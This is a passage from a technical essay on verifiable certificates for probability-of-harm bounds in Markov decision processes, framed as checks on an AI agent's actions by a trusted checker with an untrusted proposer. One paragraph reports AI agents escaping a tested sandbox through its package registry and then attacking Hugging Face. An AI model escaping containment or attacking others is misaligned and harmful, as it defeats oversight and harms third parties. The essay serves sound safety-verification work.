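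Chatterjee and colleagues derive the same result from the Knaster–Tarski theorem. They apply it to the operation that replaces each *x*(*s*) with the highest expected value that any action gives one step later, leaving the bad states at 1. The true probabilities are the smallest fixed point of this operation, meaning the smallest values that it leaves unchanged. The theorem implies that the smallest fixed point lies at or below any *x* that the operation does not raise in any state, which is what the checker's second condition requires of *x*.

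Each transition of the model appears in one sum, so the checker reads the model once. It does one multiplication and one addition per transition and one comparison per action. It can process the states in any order and, unlike Lean's kernel when it compares two expressions, it never has to choose how to proceed. The checking time is linear in the size of the explicit model if the numbers are short. An untrusted proposer could slow the checker down with fractions a million digits long, but the checker can reject numbers above a certain length.

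Because the second condition covers every action, the bound holds even if the agent acts as badly as possible later. For the robot vacuum cleaner, the smallest certificate of this kind gives 1/21 for the room and 1/7 for the edge, since the robot might sweep along the edge, so it doesn't support the claim of 1/100. If the checker tests only the actions that the cautious policy chooses, the numbers 1/101 and 3/101 pass and the claim holds. The proposer doesn't have to send the policy, because the checker can work out from the numbers which actions satisfy the inequality. If every state has at least one such action, an agent that always picks one reaches a bad state with probability at most *x*(*s*).

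A failed check does not show that the bound is false. Under the cautious policy, 1/101 for the room and 1/10 for the edge are both true upper bounds, but together they fail the check, because the expected value after a minute of cleaning is about 0.017, which is more than 1/101. The proposer then has to look for numbers that pass. If the bound is true, such numbers exist, because the exact probabilities satisfy every inequality.

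### Lower bounds

Sometimes we need a lower bound on a probability. The owner of the vacuum cleaner may want to know that it will return to its dock with probability at least 0.95, or a designer may want proof that an action the checker refused was dangerous. Reversing the inequality is not enough to prove a lower bound. Suppose the machine in the earlier example also has a "wait" action that leaves it in *s*. If *x*(*s*) = 1, waiting keeps the expected value at 1, so the reversed inequality holds, but no policy breaks the machine with probability above 0.02. The induction fails because the probability of breaking from *s* with no steps left is 0, and it would need to be at least *x*(*s*).

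Chatterjee and colleagues solve this by adding a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. Target states have rank 0, and every state with *x*(*s*) above zero must have a finite rank. To certify that some policy reaches the target with probability at least *x*(*s*), each state of finite rank outside the target must have an action that keeps the expected value at or above *x*(*s*) and has a positive probability of leading to a state of lower rank. This prevents the policy from putting off progress forever. With *x*(*s*) = 1, only waiting keeps the expected value high enough, and it leads back to the same rank, so the checker rejects the certificate. With *x*(*s*) = 0.02, running the machine also keeps the expected value high enough and can lead to the broken state, which has rank 0, so *s* can have rank 1. If the lower bound has to hold under every policy, every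 action in these states must have a possible successor of lower rank. In both cases, checking the ranks takes one more pass over the model.

An agent's checker mostly needs upper bounds on the probability of harm, and these require no ranking function. An upper bound on the highest expected cost does require one, in addition to a number for each state, because under the usual convention a run that never reaches its end has infinite cost.

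### Farkas certificates

The same inequalities appear in linear programming, which finds the best solution to a set of linear inequalities. In *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019), the condition for an upper bound under every policy is **Az** ≥ **b**. The vector **z** holds the certificate's numbers. For each state and action, the matrix **A** has a row and **b** has the probability that the action leads directly to the target. For the original machine, this is the single inequality 0.5*z* ≥ 0.01, a rearrangement of the earlier condition.

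The name comes from Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted combination of them gives a contradiction. The weights then certify that no solution exists. In an MDP, we can interpret the weights as the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The machine spends an average of two minutes in *s* and breaks with probability 0.01 in each minute, which certifies that the probability of breaking is at least 0.02.

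The lemma therefore provides a certificate for every true bound and a different kind of certificate for the negation of every false one. For explicit models, claims about all possible futures avoid the problem described earlier, where a true claim may have no short certificate. Linear programs can also be solved in polynomial time, so a checker could compute the probability without a certificate. The certificate is still useful because checking it is faster than solving the linear program, and because the checking code is short enough to verify.

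A policy on its own would usually be a smaller certificate, but Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the user would have to compute its probability of success, which is less straightforward than testing inequalities. They extend Farkas certificates to questions with several requirements, such as whether some policy can reach a goal with probability at least 0.9 while encountering an error with probability at most 0.2. This pair of requirements is close to what we want from an agent that should be both useful and safe. Checking several requirements takes a larger model, because each state must also record which of the relevant sets the agent has visited so far. With *k* sets, the number of states can grow by a factor of up to 2^*k*.

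A certificate can also be smaller than the model. Any state with *x*(*s*) = 1 passes automatically, because an average of numbers that are at most 1 is at most 1. The proposer can leave such states out and let the checker treat them as bad. If a robot can do its job on one floor of a building, the certificate may only need to cover that floor. Funke and colleagues study the closely related problem of finding the smallest part of a model that still guarantees a stated probability of reaching a goal when every exit from that part counts as failure. They prove that deciding whether such a part of a given size exists is NP-complete, even for models with no choices and no cycles. In their experiments on two models without choices, exact searches for the smallest part nearly always reached the 30-minute limit, but a heuristic often found quite small ones. A heuristic is enough here because a certificate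 that is larger than necessary is still valid.

Farkas certificates assume that the agent cannot stay forever in a set of states without reaching an outcome. The "wait" action breaks this assumption. A standard preprocessing step merges such sets, called end components, but somebody then has to trust or check the merging. The newer certificates from Chatterjee and colleagues use ranking functions to remove the restriction, so no merging is needed.

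### Where the numbers come from

Most programs that compute these probabilities use value iteration. It starts with 1 for the bad states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly replaces each number with the highest expected value one step later. For the machine without the "wait" action, the numbers for *s* are 0, 0.01, 0.015, 0.0175 and so on, approaching 0.02. The program usually stops when a round changes the numbers by less than a tolerance such as a millionth.

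This stopping rule is unsound. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, note that the result can be far from the true probability however small the tolerance is. For example, suppose a slower machine breaks with probability one in ten million each minute, finishes safely with the same probability, and otherwise carries on. Its probability of eventually breaking is one half. But the first round raises the number for *s* from 0 to one in ten million, which is less than a millionth, so the program stops and reports that the machine is almost perfectly safe. If the program instead measured the change relative to the current number, it would stop after about 900,000 rounds at about 0.083, still far below one half.

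The certificate check catches both errors. If *x*(*s*) is one in ten million, the expected value one step later is nearly twice that, so the checker rejects the certificate. This matters because value iteration approaches the answer from below, so stopping too early makes harm look less likely than it is.

Interval iteration avoids the problem by running a second sequence from above, starting at 1 for every state that might lead to harm. For the faster machine, the upper numbers are 1, 0.51, 0.265 and so on, and the lower numbers are the same as before. The gap halves each round and falls below a millionth after 20 rounds. The slower machine would need about 69 million rounds. If the arithmetic is exact, every upper number is a valid certificate, so stopping early makes the bound looser but not false. The program has to merge end components before it starts, because with the "wait" action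 available the upper number would otherwise stay at 1 forever.

### Rounding

Exact arithmetic is slow when a program repeats it many times, because the fractions gain more and more digits. Probabilistic model checkers, the programs that compute these probabilities, therefore usually use floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits and round the result of each operation. Even tiny rounding errors can invalidate a certificate, because the two sides of some inequalities are equal at the exact probabilities.

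We can see this by rounding the vacuum cleaner's probabilities to four decimal places. Under the cautious policy they are 1/101, about 0.009901, and 3/101, about 0.029703, which round to 0.0099 and 0.0297. The room's inequality then holds with equality, but the edge's fails, because 0.98 × 0.0099 + 0.02 is 0.029702, which is more than 0.0297. If we round both probabilities up instead, to 0.0100 and 0.0298, both inequalities hold. This certificate still proves the claim of 1/100, and its numbers are shorter than the exact fractions would be in a larger model.

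Safe rounding applies this idea to every operation. Processors that follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, can round all results up or all results down. Interval iteration with safe rounding rounds the upper sequence up and the lower sequence down, so the true probability stays between them. But the two sequences may converge more slowly, or stop before they meet.

Chatterjee and colleagues also use smoothing, which moves each number only part of the way towards its new value. If the weight on the old value is 0.9, the machine's upper number drops from 0.03 to 0.0295 in one round, rather than to 0.025. The numbers converge more slowly, but they stay further above the point where the inequality would fail, so a rounding error is less likely to push them past it. Smoothing doesn't change which certificates are valid.

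They then recheck the result in exact arithmetic. A floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a program can convert it exactly. The check takes only one pass, so the fractions don't grow as they would over many rounds. If rounding has spoiled a certificate, the checker rejects it, and the proposer can try again with different settings.

In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) measured how much this division of labour helps. They studied discounted rewards instead of reachability, with a reward counting for 5 per cent less with each step of delay. They wrote solvers and proved them correct in the prover Isabelle. With exact fractions and a limit of four hours per problem, verified value iteration solved 24 of 47 planning problems. The combination solved as many as 40 when an unverified floating-point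 program did all but the last iteration and the verified program did that one in exact arithmetic.

With discounting, each round brings the numbers at least 5 per cent closer to the true values, so if a round changes them by at most *d*, the new numbers are within 19*d* of the true values. This makes the usual stopping rule sound for discounted rewards. Reachability has no such guaranteed rate of progress, as the slow machine shows, so its certificates have to use the inequalities instead.

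### Certifying a benchmark set

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm, a widely used probabilistic model checker, and tested them on 447 problems, most of them from a standard benchmark collection. Each certificate gave an upper and a lower bound for every state, with a relative difference of at most one millionth between the two. The limits were 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory.

Standard interval iteration produced many invalid certificates. Safe rounding and smoothing each led to more valid ones, and the best version combined safe rounding with a little smoothing. Some invalid certificates remained, partly because Storm converted the model's exact probabilities to the nearest floating-point numbers before it began. The other main method was exact policy iteration, which solves the equations for one policy in exact fractions, improves the policy and repeats. All its certificates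 were valid, and it was surprisingly fast for an exact method. Each method solved many problems that the other could not, and together they solved and certified 396 of the 447, or 89 per cent.

That percentage applies only to models of manageable size, because most of the benchmark problems were included only if Storm could build the explicit model within five minutes. Storm usually produced the certificate within a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually ran out of time above 10 million states. Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as exact policy iteration without one, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as interval iteration without one.

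A separate program then checked the exported certificates. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the certificate conditions imply the bounds, and used Isabelle to generate this checker, which computes with exact fractions. It finished within a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states, and usually within 30 seconds for about a million, which is up to 30 microseconds per state. Lean's official checker takes about 18 microseconds per line of the exported Mathlib file. States and lines of proof are different units, and the computers were different, but the two checks take roughly similar time per unit at this scale.

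The probability checker could probably be much faster. Its main bottleneck was parsing the text files that contain the model and certificate, rather than testing the inequalities, and Chatterjee and colleagues plan a more efficient file format. But even a much faster checker could not read a million states in the time an agent may have between two actions, unless it had read most of them in advance.

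### Proving the solver correct instead

Kohlen and colleagues instead proved the floating-point solver itself correct, so its answers need no certificate. They first proved in Isabelle that interval iteration gives correct bounds with real numbers. They then replaced the real numbers step by step with floating-point numbers that are never below the true value in the upper sequence and never above it in the lower one. This works because adding and multiplying non-negative numbers preserves such bounds. Multiplying negative numbers can break them. For example, −2 is less than 1, but −2 times −2 is 4, which is more than 1 times 1. The method can exclude negative numbers because probabilities are never negative.

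The result is a program in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers translate into machine code. Kohlen and colleagues added it to the model checker mcsta and ran it on 49 problems with between one million and 100 million states. It was about as fast as mcsta's two unverified versions, one with standard rounding and one with safe rounding. No run reached the ten-minute limit. The verified program used about 20 per cent more memory than the version with standard rounding, as did the unverified version with safe rounding, so verification did not cause the increase.

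These times show that a verified solver doesn't have to be slow. They aren't enough to conclude that verified solving is faster than certification, because they cover only the iterations, not building the model or merging end components, and were measured on a computer with 128 GB of memory. The proof guarantees that the bounds are correct after any number of rounds, but not that the floating-point sequences will meet, although they came within a millionth of each other on all 49 problems.

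With certification, programmers can change the solver without having to prove anything again. Kohlen and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but they worry that a checker would also need proof that the model contains no troublesome end components, and that reading the whole model might limit the checker's speed. The concern about end components applies to lower bounds. For an upper bound on harm, the inequalities are sufficient with or without end components. The concern about speed is more serious, because Chatterjee and colleagues' checker spent a lot of time parsing.

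### What remains in the trusted base

Both approaches address errors that have occurred in practice. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for another supposedly sound method had an omission that affected one of 78 benchmark models, and that mcsta's older interval iteration for expected rewards never finished on some inputs. Chatterjee and colleagues found bugs in their own additions to Storm by checking the certificates. The approaches still require trust in different things, as the table shows. All of them also require trust in the processor and in the step that turns a model's description into an explicit model.

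| Method | What else has to be correct |
|---|---|
| Value iteration with the usual stopping rule | Nothing would be enough, since the rule can give wrong answers even in exact arithmetic |
| Unverified interval iteration with safe rounding | The whole solver, including the merging of end components |
| Verified interval iteration (Kohlen and colleagues) | Isabelle, the LLVM compiler, the processor's directed rounding, the merging of end components, and the code that converts probabilities to floating-point numbers |
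| Certificate with a verified checker (Chatterjee and colleagues) | Isabelle and its code generator, the compiler for the generated code, exact arithmetic on whole numbers, and the code that exports and parses the files |

For an agent with an untrusted proposer, the method in the last row is the most attractive because it removes both the solver and floating-point arithmetic from the trusted base.

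The conversion from description to explicit model is a bigger gap. People usually describe a model with variables and rules in a language such as PRISM or Jani, and Storm expands the description into a list of states and transitions. Nobody has verified this step in Storm. If it left out the transition from the edge of the staircase to the floor below, the certificate could put the robot's probability of falling at 0, and the verified checker would accept it because the claim would be true of the list. A person can judge whether a page of rules describes the staircase properly, but not whether a list of a million states does. The description is the counterpart of Carneiro's readable specification file, but this checker doesn't read it.

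One solution is to verify the program that expands the description. Alternatively, the checker could read the description directly and generate each state's transitions when it needs them, so nobody would have to trust a separately built list. The checker would still need a number for every state not treated as bad, so the problem of the building with thirty doors would remain.

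## Why compactly described models may have no short certificates

A model with *k* yes-or-no variables has 2^*k* states, so 20 variables give about a million states. The verified checker by Chatterjee and colleagues usually handled a million states within 30 seconds. If its running time kept growing in proportion to the number of states, 40 variables would take it about a year, and 60 variables about a million years. These figures are extrapolations, since nobody has run the checker on models that large. Making the checker a thousand times faster would let it handle only ten more variables in the same time. The certificate also grows in proportion to the number of states. At eight bytes per state, a certificate for 40 variables would take up almost 9 terabytes.

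The list of transitions can be even longer. *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes a group of factories whose workers decide each day whether to strike. Each factory has one variable and its own probabilities of starting and ending a strike. Any combination of strikes can follow any other, so *n* factories have 2^*n* states and 4^*n* transitions. The model checkers Storm and PRISM handled no more than 15 factories, which have 32,768 states but over a billion transitions. In PRISM's language, each extra factory adds about one line to the description.

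The description stays short because it gives rules for each variable instead of listing the states. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, gives the example of building a sand castle, with one variable for the moat and one for the castle. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building then succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Digging twice produces a moat with probability 3/4, so building after that succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 7/16. The number of cases to add up can double with each yes-or-no variable, so a model with 40 of them can have about a trillion cases.

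### How hard the questions are

Perhaps a clever method could avoid adding up the cases. To describe how likely this is, complexity theorists use three classes of questions that are at least as large as NP:

- PP contains questions about majorities, such as whether more than half of all sequences of forty coin flips make a short program report a bad outcome.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
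- EXPTIME contains the questions that a program can answer in exponential time.

Each class contains the one before it. A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other question in the class can be quickly translated into it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class.

The main results for MDPs come from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987), *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997), a later paper by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, and *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999). In the table, θ is a given threshold.

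| Model | Question | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Which policy is best? | Polynomial time | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| Compact, with a given plan that has no loops | Does the plan succeed with probability above θ? | PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Compact, with a given plan that may loop | Does the plan succeed with probability above θ? | PSPACE-complete | Littman and colleagues |
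| Compact, polynomially many steps | Does any policy succeed with probability above θ? | PSPACE-complete | Littman |
| Compact, no limit on steps | Does any policy succeed with probability above θ? | EXPTIME-complete | Littman |
| Partly observed, no limit on steps | Does any plan succeed with probability above θ? | Undecidable | Madani and colleagues |

These results are about reaching a goal, but the mathematics is the same if the "goal" is a bad state. A reachability bound holds when the answer to "is the probability above δ?" is no. PP, PSPACE and EXPTIME are closed under complement (swapping the yes and no answers to a question in the class gives another question in the class), so checking a bound is as hard as answering the corresponding question in the table.

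The PP result already holds for a plan with a single step. Littman and colleagues start from the PP-complete problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a list of clauses. They build a model in which one action flips a fair coin for each variable, marks every true clause, and sets a last variable, "satisfied", if all the clauses are marked. With the clauses "*a* or *b*" and "*b* or *c*", five of the eight assignments satisfy both, so the action reaches its goal with probability 5/8. If we rename the last variable "fallen", the same construction gives a robot whose risk of falling after one action is as hard to bound as any problem in PP.

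Loops make the problem harder because a compact model can run for a very long time before an accident occurs. Forty variables can serve as a binary counter that goes through a trillion values before it triggers one. In their proof for looping plans, Littman and colleagues let the variables represent a computer's memory and let one action carry out one step of its program. Repeating the action runs the program, so even without randomness, deciding whether the plan ever reaches the goal means deciding whether the program ever accepts its input.

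The result also depends on how the model's numbers are written. For explicit MDPs, the best policy for a fixed number of steps can be found in polynomial time if the number of steps itself counts towards the size of the problem. If only the digits count, and a billion has just ten, computing an optimal policy is EXPTIME-complete, as Kiefer, Novotný and colleagues proved. Limits on total cost can have a similar effect. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) analyses MDPs with a counter that can only go up, such as one for fuel used. For these, it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether some policy meets a combination of cost conditions with a given probability. The paper leaves open whether the problem is easier with a single cost limit. So a model with a short list of states can still be compact in the sense that matters here, because one of its numbers is large.

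### From hard questions to missing certificates

A question can be hard to answer and still have short certificates, as with sudoku. So we need a further argument to show that reachability bounds on compact models probably lack them.

The argument uses the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP and coNP to questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every", such as "is there a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move that wins?" The hierarchy collapses if, beyond some level, further alternations add no new problems. Most complexity theorists expect that it doesn't.

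Suppose every true claim of the form "in this compact model, this one-step plan leads to a bad state with probability at most δ" had a polynomial-length certificate, and a sound deterministic program could check these certificates in polynomial time.

1. Deciding whether such a claim is true would then be in NP, by the definition of NP.
2. This decision is PP-complete, so every question in PP would be in NP.
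3. By a theorem that Seinosuke Toda published in 1991, a polynomial-time program can answer any question in the polynomial hierarchy if it can put questions to a PP solver and get instant answers.
4. By step 2, each of the solver's answers would have a short certificate, whether the answer was yes or no. Someone could therefore run Toda's program, attach a certificate to every answer, and hand over the whole record as one certificate.
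5. Every question in the hierarchy would then be in NP, and the hierarchy would collapse.

The collapse also follows without Toda's theorem. PP contains coNP, so step 2 already implies that NP equals coNP, the same unlikely equality that would give every propositional tautology a short proof. Toda's theorem shows that short certificates for PP would also have to work for questions at least as hard as those on every level of the hierarchy.

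By the same reasoning, if short certificates always existed for bounds on a given plan with loops, NP would equal PSPACE. If they always existed for bounds that must hold under every policy, NP would equal EXPTIME. A bound that holds however badly an agent behaves later is of this second kind. Theorists have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P, so some problems in EXPTIME cannot be solved in polynomial time. They have not proved that EXPTIME is larger than NP, though few expect the two to be equal.

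Using the plan itself as the certificate does not remove the difficulty. Littman and colleagues show that deciding whether a good plan of limited size exists is NP^PP-complete. A proposer can write down such a plan in polynomial space, but the checker must still answer a PP question to confirm that the plan is good. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) shows that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some compact MDPs have policies too long to serve as short certificates, because writing them down takes more than polynomial space.

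This argument is about the worst case, so a particular kitchen robot may still have a short certificate. If the hierarchy doesn't collapse, no format for short certificates covers every true bound on every compact model, but the argument doesn't identify which bounds a format will miss. Littman and colleagues cite early experiments in which random PP questions behaved much like random NP questions, which suggests that heuristics for NP might work on them too. The hard cases may also depend on exact thresholds. When more than a trillion sequences of coin flips are possible, one extra bad sequence can make a bound of one half false. An engineer who needs only a looser bound may find a short certificate for it. The argument also doesn't apply to checkers that sample or question the proposer and accept a small chance of error.

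### Claims about every step

In some settings even certificates of unlimited length are not enough. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) contrasts the claim that a sentence has a proof with the claim that a program never does anything forbidden. The first is Σ₁, meaning that one finite object, the proof, is enough to establish it. The second is Π₁, meaning that it covers every input and every number of steps. One violation refutes it, but passed tests establish it only if they cover every case. The paper's example is a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped through the sandbox's package registry by combining previously unknown vulnerabilities, then attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

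A reachability bound over an unlimited future has the same form. It means that for every *n*, the probability of reaching a bad state within *n* steps is at most δ. If the bound is false, that probability exceeds δ for some particular *n*.

A finite proof can still establish a claim about every step. Kang and Kim describe the usual method, which is to use an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step, and rules out a violation. The certificates for explicit models generalize this idea by letting the numbers *x*(*s*) be fractions, which allows for some risk. If all the numbers are 0 or 1, the condition on expected values means that a state with 0 can lead only to states with 0, so "*x* is 0" is an invariant.

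Turing's theorem on the halting problem implies that no sound certificate format covers every safe program if memory is unlimited. Kang and Kim also prove that a better proposer doesn't change this, since it affects only the order in which candidates reach the checker. A real computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* states, so one could in principle check them all, but state explosion makes this impossible in practice for a machine with billions of bits.

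Partial observation makes the problem undecidable again, even when the model has finitely many states. A robot with a poor camera may be unable to tell whether it is at the edge of the stairs, so its actions can depend only on what it has seen. Madani and colleagues proved that, without a limit on the number of steps, no program can always decide whether some plan succeeds with probability above a threshold. They extended the result to approximate versions and to problems where the aim is to avoid certain states.

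This implies that some true bounds have no certificate at all. If a plan reaches a bad state with probability above δ, that probability already exceeds δ after finitely many steps, and those steps of the plan are a certificate that anyone can check by calculation. Suppose that whenever no such plan exists, that fact also had a finite certificate. A program could then decide whether such a plan exists by trying all possible certificates of both kinds until it found a valid one, but no program can decide this. Unlike the argument about short certificates, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

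An agent can avoid the problem by submitting one finite plan. Littman and colleagues pair every state of the model with every step of the plan, which gives an ordinary model without choices. With 1,000 states and a ten-step plan, there are 10,000 pairs, and the checker can test one number for each. The checker can instead assume that the agent sees everything. A bound that holds for every fully informed policy also holds for a robot with a poor camera, though the bound may be higher than necessary.

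Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that planning with partial observation is then PSPACE-complete. They also show that an agent most likely can't carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited computation in advance.

### What makes some large models easy

A certificate for a compact model can be a short formula that computes *x*(*s*) from the variables, rather than a list with a number for each state. The checker then has to confirm that the inequality holds in every state. If each action has only a few possible outcomes, a SAT solver can search for a state where the inequality fails. If there is none, the solver's proof, with hints, becomes part of the certificate. That proof may still be exponentially long, so this works only if the model has some structure that keeps the proof short.

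Symmetry is the simplest such structure. If a building has thirty doors and the rules treat them all alike, only the number of open doors matters. The model then needs 31 states for the doors instead of about a billion. Storm can look for states that behave alike and merge them. Merging doesn't help with the factories, because each has different probabilities.

Holtzen and colleagues instead exploit the factories' independence. They ask how likely it is that all the factories are on strike at once within a given number of days. For a single day, starting with no strikes, the answer is the product of the factories' probabilities of starting a strike, and computing it takes no longer than reading those probabilities. Storm and PRISM have trouble because they store the probability of every transition. They can do so in a decision diagram, a graph that tests one variable at a time and stores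 identical parts only once. But the diagram needs a separate end point for every distinct probability, and the number of distinct probabilities grows exponentially with the number of factories. With ten factories, the diagram has 1.9 million nodes.

Holtzen and colleagues' tool, Rubicon, uses a decision diagram to store which sequences of events lead to a strike at every factory, and stores the probabilities separately. Three factories have 8 possible sequences over one day and 64 over two, but many sequences share parts, so the diagram can stay small. Rubicon computes the answer in time proportional to the diagram's size. It handled models with about ten times as many states as the other tools, and making the factories depend on one another hardly slowed it down. But it covers only a fixed number of days, and it also eventually runs out of time.

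Abstraction makes a model smaller by leaving out details and assuming the worst about them. Suppose a robot falls down the stairs with probability 0.001 per trip if the stair door is shut and 0.02 if it is open. A model without doors has to use 0.02. That bound holds for all billion configurations, so it is enough to certify a limit of 0.03, but not a limit of 0.01, even if the door is nearly always shut. Keeping the stair door in the model and leaving out the other 29 may fix this. An untrusted proposer can choose which details to leave out, as long as the checker confirms that the smaller model never understates the risk.

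Composition builds a certificate for the whole model out of certificates for its parts. For example, suppose that a kitchen robot watches a stove while its arm chops vegetables. Each task is either running, finished or in a bad state, with these probabilities for each minute that it runs:

| Task | Accident | Finishes safely | Continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.9 |
| Arm | 0.002 | 0.098 | 0.9 |

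While the stove is running, its certificate gives the number 0.01, because 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01. The arm's certificate gives 0.02, because 0.002 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.02. We can add the two certificates to get one for both tasks together, which gives 0.03 when both are running. The sum passes the check because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. So the probability of at least one accident is at most 0.03. If the tasks are independent, the true probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298, so the bound is only 0.0002 too high.

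Adding also works if accidents tend to happen together, for example because a power cut affects both tasks, as long as each task's own inequality still holds. With thirty such tasks, the combined model would have 3^30 (about 206 trillion) states, but the certificate would need only 90 numbers.

The method becomes less precise when one task changes the risk of another. Suppose that, while the stove is running, its heat doubles the arm's risk to 0.004 per minute and lowers the arm's chance of finishing to 0.096 per minute. A separate certificate for the arm has to be calculated as if the stove were always on, so the arm's risk bound rises to 0.04 and the total bound to 0.05. The true probability is only about 0.040, because the stove often finishes first. Sometimes only the combination is dangerous, as when the arm holds a towel over a lit burner. Neither task is in a bad state by itself, so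 someone has to notice the danger and write a certificate that covers both.

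## Checking probability bounds over continuous states

The angle of a robot's elbow or the temperature of a burner can take infinitely many values, so a certificate for a model with even one such variable can't give a number for each state. The proposer has to send a formula instead, as it could for a compact model, and the checker has to confirm that an inequality holds at every point of a continuous space.

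### Supermartingale certificates

Suppose the claim is that an agent with a given policy ever reaches a bad state with probability at most δ. A supermartingale certificate for this claim is a function *V* of the state with four properties:

- *V* is never negative.
- *V* is at most 1 in every state where the agent may start.
- *V* is at least 1/δ in every bad state.
- In every state where *V* is below 1/δ, the expected value of *V* after one step is at most its current value.

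Control engineers call such functions stochastic barrier functions or barrier certificates. They differ from the certificates for explicit models only in scale, since dividing every *x*(*s*) by δ gives a *V* with these properties.

For example, suppose a machine has two errors, *x* and *y*. Each minute, *x* moves to the average of *x* and *y*, while *y* either vanishes or stays the same, with probability 1/2 each. The machine starts with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, and it breaks if *x*² + *y*² ever reaches 1.5. Let *V* be *x*² + *y*². This is 1 at the start and at least 1.5 in every bad state, so δ is 2/3. One minute later, the expected value of *V* is ((*x* + *y*)/2)² + *y*²/2. Subtracting this from *V* leaves

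¼(*x* − *y*)² + ½*x*²,

which can't be negative. So *V* is never expected to rise, and one line of algebra has covered infinitely many states. The bound of 2/3 is true but loose. The machine breaks only if *y* stays the same for the first two minutes, which has probability 1/4.

The general bound follows from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Let *q* be the probability that *V* reaches 1/δ within *n* steps, and suppose *V* is frozen when it first does. *V* is not expected to rise before the freeze and doesn't change after it, so its expected value after *n* steps is still at most 1. That expected value is also at least *q*/δ, because *V* is at least 1/δ with probability *q* and is never negative. Therefore *q* is at most δ. This holds for every *n*, so the probability of ever reaching a bad state is also at most δ.

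*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) strengthens the fourth condition so that the certificate also proves that the agent finishes its task. Outside a target region, the expected value of *V* must fall by at least a fixed amount in each step. Because *V* is never negative, this can't continue forever, so the agent eventually enters the target or *V* reaches 1/δ. The second outcome has probability at most δ, so the agent reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − δ.

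### Which formulas are enough

As with explicit models, every true bound has a certificate in the original sense, namely the function that gives the exact probabilities, divided by δ. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) makes essentially this point in a remark. But there may be no practical way to write this function down, and a proposer that uses only one kind of formula may miss certificates that need another kind.

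One of their examples shows how this can happen. In each round, a gambler wins a dollar with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49, and stops when the money runs out. A gambler with *x* dollars goes broke with probability (49/51)^*x*, which is about 67 per cent for ten dollars. This formula leads directly to a certificate. Winning a dollar multiplies it by 49/51 and losing one multiplies it by 51/49, so each round multiplies its expected value by 0.51 × 49/51 + 0.49 × 51/49 = 0.49 + 0.51 = 1.

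No polynomial can certify any bound below 1 for this gambler. The polynomial would have to be higher in bad states than at the start, so it can't be constant, and a nonconstant polynomial that is never negative grows without limit as *x* does. The gambler is certain either to go broke or to become richer without limit, and in both cases the polynomial reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, the probability of reaching 1/δ is at most δ, so δ can't be below 1. As with the pigeonhole principle, whether a short certificate exists depends on the language we write it in.

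Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) prove that certificates exist for a much wider range of claims about infinite behaviour, on models whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For claims about probabilities, the certified bound can be as close as we like to the true probability. These results put no limit on a certificate's length or on the time needed to check it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency supported the work under its Safeguarded AI programme.

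### Checking one point per cell

If *V* is a neural network, there is usually no simple identity to prove. A checker can instead cut the space into small cells, test one point in each, and use a Lipschitz constant to bound the function over the rest of the cell. If a function has Lipschitz constant *K*, moving a distance *r* changes its value by at most *Kr*.

Let the slack at a state be *V* minus the expected value of *V* one step later. Suppose the slack has Lipschitz constant 10 and every point in a cell is within 0.01 of the cell's centre. Then the slack anywhere in the cell is at most 0.1 below its value at the centre, so if it is more than 0.1 at the centre, it is positive throughout the cell.

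Žikelić and colleagues calculate the constant from separate limits for *V*, the policy and the dynamics (the function that gives the next state):

*K* = *L*_V(*L*_f(*L*_π + 1) + 1).

If the state moves by *r*, the policy's action moves by at most *L*_π*r*, so the next state moves by at most *L*_f(*L*_π + 1)*r*. The value of *V* at the next state therefore changes by at most *L*_V*L*_f(*L*_π + 1)*r*. The last 1 in the formula accounts for the change in *V* at the current state. The next section covers how to find a good limit for a neural network.

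The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The following table assumes a space with sides of length 2, cells 0.01 wide, and a checker that tests a million cells per second.

| Dimensions | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.04 seconds |
| 3 | 8 million | 8 seconds |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 27 minutes |
| 6 | 6.4 × 10^13 | 2 years |
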